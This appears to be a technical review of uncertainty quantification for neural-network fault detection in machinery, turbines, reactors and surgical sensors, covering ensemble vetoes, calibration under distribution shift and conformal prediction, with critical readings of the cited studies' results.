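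The veto helped more with identifying which fault had occurred. When a residual responds to a fault that it should ignore, the diagnosis may rule out the true cause. The combined error measures how often the diagnosis wrongly excludes faults that should remain candidates, weighted by how often the system detects a fault, so a system that never raised an alarm would have a combined error of zero. In the two-tank system, adding the veto reduced the combined error from 3.5% to 1.1%, while the share of faulty samples detected fell only from 85% to 83%, so the drop in detection accounts for little of the improvement.

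The missed-detection rates are calculated per sample, so the truck's 50.9% does not mean that the system would miss half of all blockages, because a lasting fault gives it many more chances to detect the problem. But the paper does not use time to detection as a main measure, so it is hard to judge how long an operator would wait for an alarm.

Mohammadi and colleagues set every threshold using healthy data alone, as a plant without fault recordings would have to, so the versions they compared have different false-alarm rates. The experiment therefore does not show whether the veto does better than a wider fixed tolerance, which would also have reduced false alarms and increased missed detections.

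### Why the veto can hide a fault

The main problem with the veto is that a real fault also makes the data look unfamiliar. A leak in the upper tank, for example, may change several of the levels and flows that the networks receive as inputs. If this combination never occurred in healthy operation, the networks may disagree so strongly that the veto suppresses the alarm for the leak. A fault in the sensor whose reading the networks predict is less of a problem, provided that reading is not also an input, because the inputs remain familiar while the residual grows.

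Mohammadi and colleagues show both effects in the truck. A fault that one residual was meant to detect produced a mixture of alarms and "out of range" results. A fault that the same residual should have ignored produced mostly "out of range" results, as the veto intended. They argue that the harmless anomalies the veto removed outweighed the real faults it hid in all three systems, but they acknowledge that the balance depends on the data and could be worse elsewhere. Operators who have data only from healthy operation cannot measure this balance before installation.

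How operators handle "out of range" results therefore matters as much as the threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues intend them as warnings. If operators treat them as "no alarm", a large fault can stay hidden for as long as the inputs look unfamiliar. If they investigate every one, the veto still prevents a diagnosis based on a bad comparison, but it does not reduce the number of alerts they have to check.

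Better training data can reduce the conflict. A recording of a blockage in one part of a machine can count as normal for a residual that covers another part. Adding it to that residual's training data exposes the network to a wider range of valid inputs. Engineers can also choose which signal the network predicts and which signals it receives as inputs, and this choice affects the range of inputs it has to handle.

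Other researchers treat disagreement as a possible sign of the fault itself. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) studies an ensemble that corrects gyroscope readings. The variance among its networks increased with the strength of a disturbance, and its values under normal and disturbed conditions overlapped little. The paper suggests using this variance for fault detection. The same high value would therefore help trigger an alarm in this design and suppress one in the other. Disagreement alone does not show which response is right, because it does not identify the cause of the unfamiliar input.

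### Inputs that the networks ignore

The veto can also miss an unfamiliar input. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that an ensemble estimates uncertainty only from the patterns it has learned. Suppose oil pressure varied during training but did not help to predict temperature, so every network learned to give it almost no weight. If the pressure then drops to zero, the predictions hardly change and the networks still agree, so epistemic uncertainty stays low even though an engineer would see at once that something was wrong.

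A one-class support vector machine avoids this blind spot because it uses every input, whether or not that input helped the prediction. Mohammadi and colleagues tuned it to reject 1% of the training inputs. Its combined error was lower than the ensemble's for the tanks and the truck, but higher for the engine. It missed slightly fewer faulty samples in the truck but more in the tanks and the engine, so neither method was clearly better.

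The support vector machine has more trouble when there are many inputs. Measuring the squared distance from the average training input shows why. With two independent inputs, a shift of three standard deviations in one raises the average squared distance by 4.5 of its own standard deviations. With 100 inputs, the same shift raises it by only 0.64, which is easy to miss among ordinary variation. A plant could run both checks, but each additional veto could also cause it to miss a real fault.

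### A veto based on engine settings

Engineers can avoid part of the conflict by basing the veto on signals that a fault is unlikely to change. Weiss, Staudacher and colleagues (2022) did this for aircraft engines in *Uncertainty Quantification for Full-Flight Data Based Engine Fault Detection with Neural Networks*. Engine monitoring often uses as little as one steady reading per flight, so detecting a fault can take several flights. Weiss and colleagues instead used measurements taken every second throughout the flight.

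*In-flight Novelty Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hartwell, Montana and colleagues, 2021) compares measurements with a network's model of normal operation to decide which data need attention first. Work at the University of Stuttgart and the engine company MTU extends this approach. Its network predicts a mean and standard deviation for the core's speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow. The inputs include the fan speed, Mach number, flight phase and five controller settings, such as anti-icing and the cabin air supply.

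The training data came mainly from summer, when anti-icing is rarely on. With the engine anti-icing on, the measured exhaust temperature was close to the upper limit of the predicted range, and with the tail anti-icing on as well, it went beyond it. Weiss and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence score:

*L* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅,

where each *p* is the share of the training data in the same flight phase that had the current value of one setting. If the tail anti-icing was on for 1% of that data and each of the other settings had its current value 90% of the time, *L* is 0.0066. With the tail anti-icing off, it is 0.65. The software ignores any second in which *L* is below a limit.

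For the remaining seconds, it measures how many predicted standard deviations the three readings are from their predictions and smooths out brief peaks. It raises an alarm when the number of seconds with a large distance passes another limit.

A worn turbine changes the exhaust temperature but does not switch on the anti-icing, so it should not trigger this veto. The score is also easy to explain to a maintenance engineer. However, it covers only the controller settings, so an unfamiliar Mach number would not affect it. It also treats the settings as independent. If wing and tail anti-icing were each on for 30% of the training data but never together, they would contribute 0.09 to the score when both were on, even though the training data had no examples of that combination.

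Weiss and colleagues used recordings from 300 consecutive flights of one regional-jet engine, with the first 100 for training and validation. The recordings contained no labelled faults, so the researchers calculated the effects of 12 faults with an engine model and added them to the real measurements. Most of the faults were changes of about 1% in a component's efficiency or flow capacity.

The comparison used the same false-alarm limit for every method, unlike the ablation on the tanks, truck and petrol engine. When at most 0.5% of healthy flights could raise an alarm, adding the veto increased the average detection rate 2.8 times. The limit on large distances could also be 6.9 times lower, so alarms came sooner, on average after 7.9 minutes of faulty operation in a 75-minute flight. Without the veto, the limits had to be loose enough to tolerate the poor predictions during anti-icing,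 which also hid faults at other times.

Detection rates ranged from 92.3% for reduced efficiency in the high-pressure turbine to 3.3% for an increase in the same turbine's flow capacity. Weiss and colleagues attribute the 3.3% to the small number of sensors and call this fault the main reason for the poor average. But leaving it out raises the average only from about 67% across all 12 faults to 73%. Four other faults had rates between 47% and 57%. Detection averaged below 35% for faults that began in the last quarter of a flight, because predictions are less certain during descent and landing.

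The 0.5% false-alarm limit allows at most one false alarm in the evaluation, whether it used 200 flights or 300. The paper reports 200 test flights, but the published detection rates fit counts out of 300, so the evaluation may have included the training flights. Even with 300 independent flights, one false alarm shows only that the true rate is below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the thresholds came from a search for the best detection rates, apparently on the same flights. The simulated faults also left the settings unchanged, whereas a real fault might cause the controller or the crew to change them.

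### Widening the tolerance without a veto

Another option is to drop the veto and let uncertainty affect only the tolerance. Zgraggen, Pizza and Goren Huber (2022), in *Uncertainty Informed Anomaly Scores with Deep Learning*, took this approach with a wind turbine. An ensemble of 30 networks predicted the temperature of a gearbox bearing from the wind speed, the air temperature, the power output and the rotational speed. The anomaly score for a measured temperature *y* is

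*S* = *F*(*y*; *μ*, *σ*),

the probability that the predicted bell curve gives to temperatures at or below *y*. They set the alarm at a score above 0.9999, which means a temperature more than 3.72 predicted standard deviations above the average prediction. Every reading gets a score, so a large enough residual can trigger the alarm even if the networks disagree.

The networks were trained on three summer months and tested on data that included winter. A standard score, with the same tolerance all year, produced many false alarms in winter because the residuals were larger even without a fault. The ensemble's score avoided most of these false alarms. When the tolerance was based only on aleatoric uncertainty, it did not widen enough in winter, which supports including the disagreement between networks as well.

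The measured gain was small. Average precision, which summarises the balance between false alarms and missed detections over all thresholds, was 0.71 for the ensemble's score and 0.68 for the standard one. With a full year of training data, the figures were 0.75 and 0.74. The data had no confirmed fault labels, so Zgraggen and colleagues counted a reading as faulty if it was among the 5% with the largest residuals from another ensemble. The precision figures therefore measure agreement with that ensemble rather than how many real bearing faults the method would catch.

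Without the veto, the detector responds gradually to unfamiliar data, but the conflict remains. In the earlier example, disagreement alone raised the tolerance from 0.69 to 1.98, which made a residual of 0.85 too small to trigger the alarm. If a fault both heats the bearing and makes the networks disagree, the alarm depends on whether the residual or the tolerance grows faster.

### Density flow matching

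Faulty operation may resemble the training data if those data include faults. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching*, Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated spacecraft with both healthy and faulty parts. Four spinning wheels turned the spacecraft, and each wheel or sensor had an effectiveness between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (healthy).

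The network receives these effectiveness values along with the spacecraft's recent motion, and predicts a distribution for its next state. This distribution evolves, or "flows", over time, and training matches it to the simulated motion. To diagnose an observed path, the software looks for the set of effectiveness values *c* that makes the path most probable, by minimising

−Σ log *p*(next state | current state, *c*).

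The method therefore compares the observations with many possible faults instead of only with healthy operation. In one example with four failing wheels, its estimates of their effectiveness were off by 0.04 on average. Its timing estimates were less accurate, and it placed the start of one fault at 39.8 seconds when the fault had begun at 18 seconds.

In a harder test with simultaneous wheel and sensor faults, the software had to match noisy paths to ten fault profiles, with ten paths for each, and identified 67% correctly. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method that updates its estimates with each new reading, identified 70%. Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise their software's lower false-alarm rate, 3.67% compared with 31% for the filter.

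That comparison is doubtful because the two figures were probably calculated differently. With 100 paths and 67% accuracy, there are 33 wrong answers, and each path could be wrongly assigned to any of nine other profiles. Dividing 33 by 900 gives 3.67%. By the same calculation, a filter with 70% accuracy would have a rate of 3.33%, not 31%. Neither figure is likely to describe how often a healthy spacecraft would raise an alarm, because all ten profiles were randomly drawn faults.

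The approach also needs a simulator that can produce realistic faults. The search always returns a set of effectiveness values, even if the simulator does not include the type of fault that occurred, such as a constant sensor offset, so a check for unfamiliar data would still be necessary.

Ibrahim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the 2-Wasserstein distance between healthy and faulty behaviour. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the simulation, the distance was 0.0717 and the theoretical limit was 0.7383. They describe this as validating their analysis of detectability, but a fault with no visible effect would also fall below the upper limit. Guaranteeing detection would require a lower limit. They also treat any measured distance above zero as certifying that a fault is detectable, but the distance between two finite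 samples of healthy operation will almost always be above zero too.

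## Whether the scores follow real errors when conditions change

The tests with withheld faults and added noise mostly measured how well a score picks out unfamiliar windows, which the detector may still classify correctly. An operator also needs the score to be high on wrong answers and low on correct ones, even after conditions change.

### Three ways to compare scores with errors

If a network predicts a quantity such as a force, researchers can compute the correlation between each sample's score *u* and the size of its error *e*:

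*r* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)(*e*ᵢ − *ē*) / √[Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)² × Σ(*e*ᵢ − *ē*)²].

The correlation *r* between score and error is 1 if the error rises in exact proportion to the score and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Multiplying every score by ten leaves *r* unchanged, so a high correlation does not mean that the predicted spread has the right size.

Another test compares the error rate among accepted outputs with the error rate when the system accepts everything. If the score were random, the two rates would be equal.

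Researchers can also count the errors a detector makes with high confidence and report them as a share of all errors or of all high-confidence answers. The two percentages can be very different. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong. It is more than 99% confident in 9,000 answers, including 20 of the wrong ones. Then 20% of the errors would get past a 99% confidence threshold, but only about 0.2% of the high-confidence answers are wrong.

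### Calibration after a shift

Good calibration on a test bench can disappear in a plant even if the machines look identical. Suppose 10% of the windows on the bench are faulty, compared with 1% in the plant. For a window with a 50% probability of a fault on the bench, the odds of a fault are 1. In the plant, they are

1 × (0.01/0.99) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.091,

which is a probability of about 8%. The detector still outputs 50%, because nothing in the window has changed. Engineers who know how common faults are in the plant can correct this. A change in what the signals look like has no such simple correction.

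Much of the early research on this problem used photographs. In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of six uncertainty methods on shifted data. Software engineers then asked how useful the scores were to a complete system. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) proposed adding a supervisor, a component that rejects uncertain outputs and starts a safe fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the road.

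Weiss and Tonella extended the experiments a year later in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They set each threshold on ordinary images so that it would reject about 10% of correct answers, then applied it to corrupted images. The table gives results for a single network with softmax confidence as the score. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary images and the second is for corrupted ones.

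| | Errors if the system accepts everything | Share accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3% → 24% | 88% → 49% | under 1% → 4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 26% → 50% | 79% → 54% | 16% → 25% |
| Traffic signs | 21% → 22% | 74% → 70% | 4% → 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18% → 18% | 83% → 82% | 11% → 11% |

The corruption hardly affected accuracy on the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so the other two rows are more informative. On the digits, the supervisor rejected about half of the corrupted images and kept the error rate among the rest to 4%. On ImageNet, it halved the error rate, but a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong. A threshold set under familiar conditions can therefore remove many errors after a shift and still let the error rate rise above its original level.

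No method was best on every data set. Ensembles ranked well overall. Weiss and Tonella found that a single network's softmax output did better than dropout in their experiments, even though softmax has a weaker theoretical basis. More recent studies have tested scores on industrial and medical sensors, with mixed results.

### A surgical force sensor that loses channels

Some of the clearest evidence in favour of uncertainty scores comes from a force sensor for surgical robots. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor thin enough for a catheter. Each of its four optical fibres contains two gratings, and each grating reflects a wavelength of light that shifts when the fibre stretches. A network uses the eight grating signals to estimate the force on the tip in three directions, and a broken fibre removes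 two of those signals.

The network receives a list of the working channels and outputs a mean and a variance for each direction. During training, Sun and colleagues hid random channels, which increased the network's errors. The network therefore learned to predict a larger variance when important channels were missing. The usual loss for a mean and variance is meant to capture noise, but here it also captured uncertainty from missing information.

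One study tested every possible combination of missing channels on 13,251 samples. The typical error rose from 0.0066 newtons with all eight channels to 0.0126 newtons with four. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error also rose, from 0.738 with all channels to 0.815 with four missing. With four missing, the rank correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for both dropout and an ensemble of five networks.

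With four channels missing, about 88% of all predictions were within 0.02 newtons of the true force, the strictest limit in the study. Accepting only predictions with an uncertainty below 0.022 newtons kept 69% of them, and 98.5% of those met the limit. It follows that about 35% of the rejected predictions broke the limit, compared with 1.5% of the accepted ones, so the uncertainty score clearly separated better predictions from worse ones.

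The uncertainty estimate was less informative among the most uncertain predictions. A looser threshold of 0.044 newtons accepted 82% of predictions, of which 92.3% met the limit. This implies that about 41% of the predictions between the two thresholds broke the limit, but only about a third of those above the looser threshold did. The errors in this last group may have been larger, which would still justify stopping the robot when uncertainty is that high, as Sun and colleagues propose.

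The network had also been trained with missing channels, and its input identified which ones were missing. With four channels missing, part of the correlation probably arises because the network learned to assign higher uncertainty to bad combinations. Across the 70 possible combinations, predicted uncertainty had a correlation of 0.943 with a measure of how poorly the remaining channels determine the force. A lookup table of bad combinations might achieve some of the same effect. A fault that is not identified in the input is a harder test. When Sun and colleagues added noise to the readings with four channels missing, the error nearly tripled to 0.0358 newtons, but they did not report whether the uncertainty also rose.

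They also broke fibre connections while the sensor pressed on the liver of a live pig. The uncertainty score passed the warning threshold with four channels lost and the stop threshold with six. This test shows that the score responds to real damage, but not how well it followed the error, because there was no reference measurement of the force.

### One labelled turbine and 56 others

Most plants have far fewer correct answers than a laboratory. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, predicted nitrogen oxide emissions for 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emissions measurements. Their network has an extra output for confidence, which it learns to match to

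exp(−*e*/5),

where *e* is the size of the prediction error. The target is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0.37 for an error of 5.

On the labelled turbine, the average error fell as confidence rose, from 0.202 over all predictions to 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. Potts and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the error from the confidence, two measures of uncertainty and the distance from the training data. They converted its output into a trust score from 0 to 100 and labelled each prediction as high, medium or low trust.

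| | Labelled turbine | Other 56 turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with high trust | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Average confidence among them | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Average emissions error among them | 0.22 | Unknown |
| Average error in predicting the next sensor readings | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Trust fell on the other turbines, as it should if they operate differently. Nobody can check the emissions errors there, but the network also predicts the next sensor readings, which can be checked. Among high-trust predictions, the sensor error was more than four times as large on the other turbines as on the labelled one, and larger than the 0.46 for medium-trust predictions on the labelled turbine. Predicting sensor readings is a different task from predicting emissions, but these larger errors are a reason to doubt that "high trust" means the same thing across the fleet.

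There is also little data on the lower categories, since only 68 predictions on the labelled turbine had medium trust and only four had low trust. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds depend on how representative that turbine is.

### Confident errors on familiar inputs

Scores can fail to flag errors even when conditions have not changed. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, trained a network to find surface defects on commutators, which carry current to the rotating part of a motor. The test set contained images of 894 good and 110 defective surfaces. The network missed 19 of the defective surfaces, and it was at least 95% confident in 17 of those cases. Rejecting "good" answers below that confidence only reduced the share of wrong answers among the remaining "good" ones from 2.1% to 1.9%.

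Dong and colleagues proposed a different check, which compares two heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network. One heatmap is specific to a class, such as "defect", and the other highlights anything that stands out from the background. If the network classifies a surface as good but the "defect" heatmap closely matches the general one, the check flags the surface. It caught 10 of the 19 missed defects but also flagged 64 good surfaces.

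The comparison may make confidence look worse than it is. The confidence threshold raised 15 flags, of which two were right, and the heatmaps raised 74, of which ten were right, or about 13% in both cases. A stricter confidence threshold might therefore have caught more defects with a similar share of false flags. A more sensitive version of the heatmap check caught 17 of the 19, but it also flagged 468 of the 887 good surfaces that the network had classified correctly. The study did not test dropout or an ensemble.

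In rotating machinery, confidence can rank errors very well but still leave a few dangerous ones. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers that named a fault in bearing recordings from Paderborn and Jiangnan universities.

| | Paderborn | Jiangnan |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that named a fault | 18,032 | 1,754 |
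| Wrong answers among them | 230 | 15 |
| AUROC of softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 99% | 14 | 3 |
| Error rate among answers above 99% | 0.08% | 0.18% |

An operator who trusted only answers scored above 99% would rarely be wrong, but would still accept 6% of the errors on one data set and 20% on the other. The 20% is very uncertain because it comes from only three errors.

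Chen and colleagues use the physics of the bearing to catch some of these errors. A pit in the outer ring of the Paderborn bearing should cause about 76 shocks per second, and one in the inner ring about 124. Their network estimates this rate separately, and the system flags an answer if the estimate differs by more than 10 per second from the rate for the predicted fault. Among the confident answers, this check caught 7 of the 14 errors on Paderborn and 2 of the 3 on Jiangnan. On Paderborn, it flagged 905 confident answers to find those 7 errors.

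The analysis leaves out missed faults, because the check does not apply when the answer is "healthy". The Paderborn results included 182 faulty windows that the network classified as healthy. The published counts imply that 196 of the 230 errors in the table were false alarms on healthy bearings. The study therefore gives little information about how often the network misses a fault with high confidence. The check also misses errors that are the same in both outputs.

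### Detectors trained on simulated data

Simulations can supply the fault examples that reliable equipment does not, but they introduce their own distribution shift. Das, Gjorgiev and Sansavini (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for digital twin-driven monitoring*, trained networks to find damaged insulation on a 26.5-kilometre power line in Switzerland. They had measurements only from the healthy line, so they fitted a physical simulator to those and used it to generate faults. They repeated the fit with a random search and got ten versions of the simulator with different settings.

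The networks had to output "healthy" or one of 26 damaged segments. Ordinary networks reached 79% to 98% accuracy on new data from the version they had trained on. On data from the other versions, accuracy was 3%, about the same as guessing among 27 answers. The variance between dropout runs showed no distinct pattern that could have helped an operator. Das and colleagues did not report how the scores compared with errors on the other versions.

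The networks became more robust when they were trained on combined data from seven versions of the simulator, with the mean and variance of each signal as inputs. Their accuracy stayed above 85% on the remaining three versions. However, ordinary networks trained on averages over all ten versions performed about as well as the ones that also received the variance, so much of the improvement may come from the more varied data. A real line also provides one signal instead of an average over several simulators.

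Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023) reported more encouraging results in a reactor study, *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*. They simulated accidents at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II in which a coolant pump slows down. Networks used flows, pump speeds and other temperatures to estimate the highest temperature inside the fuel, which operators cannot observe. The system flagged an estimate if its epistemic uncertainty exceeded the level that covered 99% of the training data. The researchers set the limit for a "large" error in the same way.

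With a simple network and dropout, 2% of the large errors went unflagged. With a recurrent network, which uses a sequence of past readings, and more complicated accidents, the share rose to 6–12%, depending on the uncertainty method. The ensemble had the 12% rate, but all 978 of its unflagged errors were below 1.5 °C. If only errors above 1.5 °C count as large, the same uncertainty threshold misses none of them, though it also flags 31% of the accurate estimates.

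Raising the uncertainty threshold reduced those false flags to 1.5% and left only three large errors unflagged. But Wang and colleagues chose both limits using the evaluation data, and the new threshold was higher than any uncertainty in training. An operator would have no obvious reason to choose it before the accident. The correct temperatures also came from a simulator, so the test does not cover differences between the simulator and the reactor.

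### Why a score can stay low on a wrong answer

One reason is that a classifier's uncertainty often depends on the distance to the decision boundary, where the most likely class changes. Xue and colleagues point out that dropout and ensembles can therefore be very confident about inputs far from the training data. Suppose three networks judge a bearing only by its vibration strength *v*, and their log-odds of a fault (the logarithm of the fault probability divided by the healthy probability) are

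4(*v* − 1.9), 5(*v* − 2.0) and 6(*v* − 2.1).

At *v* = 2, close to the boundary, the three networks give fault probabilities of 60%, 50% and 35%. A broken amplifier might produce *v* = 10, far outside the training range, on a healthy bearing. The networks' log-odds are then about 32, 40 and 47, but their disagreement disappears when these are converted to probabilities, because all three are practically 100%.

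Networks that predict a temperature or a force have no such final step. If their predictions diverge from one another outside the training range, the ensemble's variance grows. This may partly explain why the scores worked better in the reactor study than classifier scores sometimes do, although these networks can also all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Shared training data cause another kind of failure. Suppose five networks are each wrong on 2% of windows. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about one window in 300 million. But if half of each network's errors come from the same gap in the recordings, all five are wrong on at least 1% of windows. Because there are only two possible answers, they then agree on the wrong one, and adding more networks does not help. The power-line networks that were trained on one version of the simulator all had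 this kind of gap.

A score can also stay low because of feature collapse, in which the network maps a new fault onto the same features as a familiar condition. Xue and colleagues address this by constraining the weights so that the features *h*(*x*) satisfy

*L*₁ × ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂ × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

for any two inputs *x* and *x*′. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one stops small differences from growing too much. The last layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the training data.

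Xue and colleagues trained models on one ethnic group in a diabetes data set and tested them on others. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 83% for every method, but average uncertainty rose by very different amounts. It doubled with dropout, became about five times as large with the new method, and became more than six times as large with an ensemble. Xue and colleagues judged the scores mainly by how closely they followed distance from the training data. This is a reasonable test for unfamiliar inputs but not for errors, because a harmless new load can also be far from the training data.

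Scores can also miss changes in readings that the networks have learned to ignore, as with the oil pressure in the residual-based detectors.

### Two plants with identical readings

Better networks and scores can reduce all of these failures, but one limit would remain. Suppose two plants use the same detector and produce identical sensor windows. In both plants, 10% of the windows contain a faint knock, and the detector classifies them as healthy. The knock comes from a loose cover in plant A, where it is harmless, and from a cracked bearing in plant B. In both plants, the detector is wrong on 1% of the other windows.

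| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the knock | Loose cover | Cracked bearing |
| Answer for windows with the knock | Healthy | Healthy |
| Uncertainty score for those windows | Same | Same |
| Error rate on those windows | 0% | 100% |
| Error rate on all windows | 0.9% | 10.9% |

A sample-level score is a function *s*(*x*, *w*) of the window *x* and the network's weights *w*. Both are the same in the two plants, so the score is too. Whether the network is wrong also depends on the bearing's true condition, which the score does not use. Random draws, as in dropout, do not help because they follow the same distribution in both plants. A monitor that compares batches of live windows with the training data would also give the same result in both.

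Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty quantification for a classifier as computing a number that always increases with the likelihood of an error. No score can do this in both plants. Windows with the knock should have lower scores than the others in plant A, where the detector is always right about them, but higher scores in plant B. A system that flags every knock would catch all the missed cracks in plant B, but in plant A it would flag only correct answers.

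Model-level estimates have the same problem. Any error rate calculated from the unlabelled windows must be the same for both plants. The true rates are 10 percentage points apart, so the estimate is wrong by at least 5 points for at least one plant.

Real plants are never exactly identical, and a small difference in the signal might reveal the cause, but only if the detector has some basis for linking that difference to a cause. Similar signals with different causes also occur in practice. In the Paderborn recordings, the network of Chen and colleagues classified 178 windows with inner-ring faults as healthy and 193 healthy windows as having inner-ring faults. They suggest that mild damage to the inner ring can resemble a healthy bearing.

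Uncertainty scores can still be useful despite this argument. A score that follows errors in one plant may well follow them in another. But this depends on an assumption about how the two plants are related, which the unlabelled windows alone cannot confirm.

Additional measurements or labelled data can remove the difficulty. A sensor on the cover would give different readings in the two plants, although engineers would still have to know how to interpret them. If every knock in a plant has the same cause, inspecting one bearing is enough to identify it. If engineers did not know that the knock mattered, they could inspect randomly chosen samples. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 26 independent samples without an error would rule out an error rate as high as plant B's with 95% confidence, but 26 windows from one bearing would not count as independent.

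### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a detector's accuracy in a new plant from unlabelled data, but all of them need an assumption that excludes cases like the two plants.

The simplest method estimates accuracy by averaging the detector's confidence. If the detector gives every answer 99% confidence, the estimated accuracy is 99%. This is nearly right for plant A, where the accuracy is 99.1%, but far too high for plant B, where it is 89.1%. The method works only if average confidence still matches accuracy in the new conditions, and a shift can change that.

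Another method gives more weight to labelled samples that resemble the new data. If *p*_old and *p*_new are the distributions of windows in the two settings, then

estimated error rate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*_new(*x*ᵢ) / *p*_old(*x*ᵢ)] × errorᵢ,

where errorᵢ is 1 if the detector is wrong about labelled sample *i* and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of the labelled windows come from light loads, with 1% errors, and 10% from heavy loads, with 8% errors. The overall error rate is 1.7%. If 80% of the new plant's windows come from heavy loads, the estimate rises to 6.6%.

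Reweighting is correct if the same window has the same probability of being faulty in both settings, an assumption called covariate shift. The two plants violate this assumption because the same knock has different causes in each. Reweighting also requires labelled examples of every kind of window that occurs in the new plant. Without recordings at heavy loads, there would be nothing to reweight for those loads. Standard conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift.

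A third approach assumes that faulty windows look the same everywhere, as do healthy ones, and that only the frequency of faults changes. This is called label shift. If the detector raises an alarm on a share *d* of faulty windows and *a* of healthy ones, and on a share *q* of all windows in the new plant, then the fraction of faulty windows there is

*π* = (*q* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

Suppose the detector catches 90% of faulty samples (*d*), raises false alarms on 2% of healthy ones (*a*), and raises alarms on 2.88% of all samples (*q*). Then 1% of samples are faulty (*π*), and the detector's overall error rate is 1% × 10% + 99% × 2%, or about 2.1%. But if the new plant has a fault type that raises no alarms, *q* falls and the estimate of *π* is too low.

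Other methods learn the relationship between a score and the error rate from labelled data, then apply it to new data. The curves that Farhad and colleagues fitted for traffic signs work this way, as does the trust score for gas turbines. These methods assume that the relationship stays the same, which is more plausible when the labelled data cover many kinds of shift. Labelled data from one turbine give little evidence of how the relationship varies across a fleet.

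A small labelled sample from the new plant can expose a badly wrong estimate. If a method predicts an error rate of 2%, then 100 independent inspections should find about two errors. Finding ten would be strong evidence that the method's assumption has failed.

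## Formal guarantees on error rates

Conformal prediction turns any anomaly score into an alarm with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate, however poor the network is, whereas practical rules for setting thresholds, such as the interquartile rule, guarantee no such limit. The proof needs one assumption about the data, and most of the practical difficulties come from that assumption.

### From a score to an alarm

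Suppose a plant has recordings of healthy operation and wants at most 1% of healthy windows to raise an alarm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train the network on some of the healthy windows and keep the other *n* for calibration.
2. Compute a score for each calibration window that is higher for more unusual windows, such as a residual or a distance from the training data.
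3. Compute the score *s* of a new window and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Convert this rank into a p-value: *p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if *p* is at or below the target rate *α*.

With 999 calibration windows and a target of 1%, the detector raises an alarm only if the new score exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score, so that no more than nine calibration scores are as high or higher. A score that exceeds all 999 gets a p-value of 0.001, which is the lowest possible, so with a target below 0.1% this detector would never raise an alarm.

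| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest calibration windows | False alarms per day at one window a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 864 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.9 |

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests plotting the p-values over time, with a line at *α*. It presents this as a way to reduce a complicated model and many sensors to a single number on a chart.

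### Why the limit holds

The assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the windows would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent windows from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but windows from a slowly wearing machine are not. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general theorem, which for this detector becomes: if a new healthy window is exchangeable with the calibration windows, then

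P(*p* ≤ *α*) ≤ *α*.

This follows from ranking the new score together with the 999 calibration scores. If the order of the scores carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability that it is among the ten highest is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only make an alarm less likely.

The argument holds regardless of what the network has learned. A network that produced random scores would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would detect only 1% of faults. However, the calibration windows must be ones the network has not trained on, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses. Networks usually fit their training windows better than new ones, so scores from training windows would be too low, and a threshold set from them would cause too many false alarms.

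### What the average leaves out

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a plant might have recorded, but a plant normally has only one. Bates and colleagues show that, for independent windows, the actual rate given a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(10, 990). About 90% of calibration sets would give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, or 470 to 1,350 false alarms a day at one window a second.

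A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration set. If the alarm sounds only above the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 1% for more than 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also developed adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration windows, their adjustment raises the lowest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005. Both methods make the detector miss more faults.

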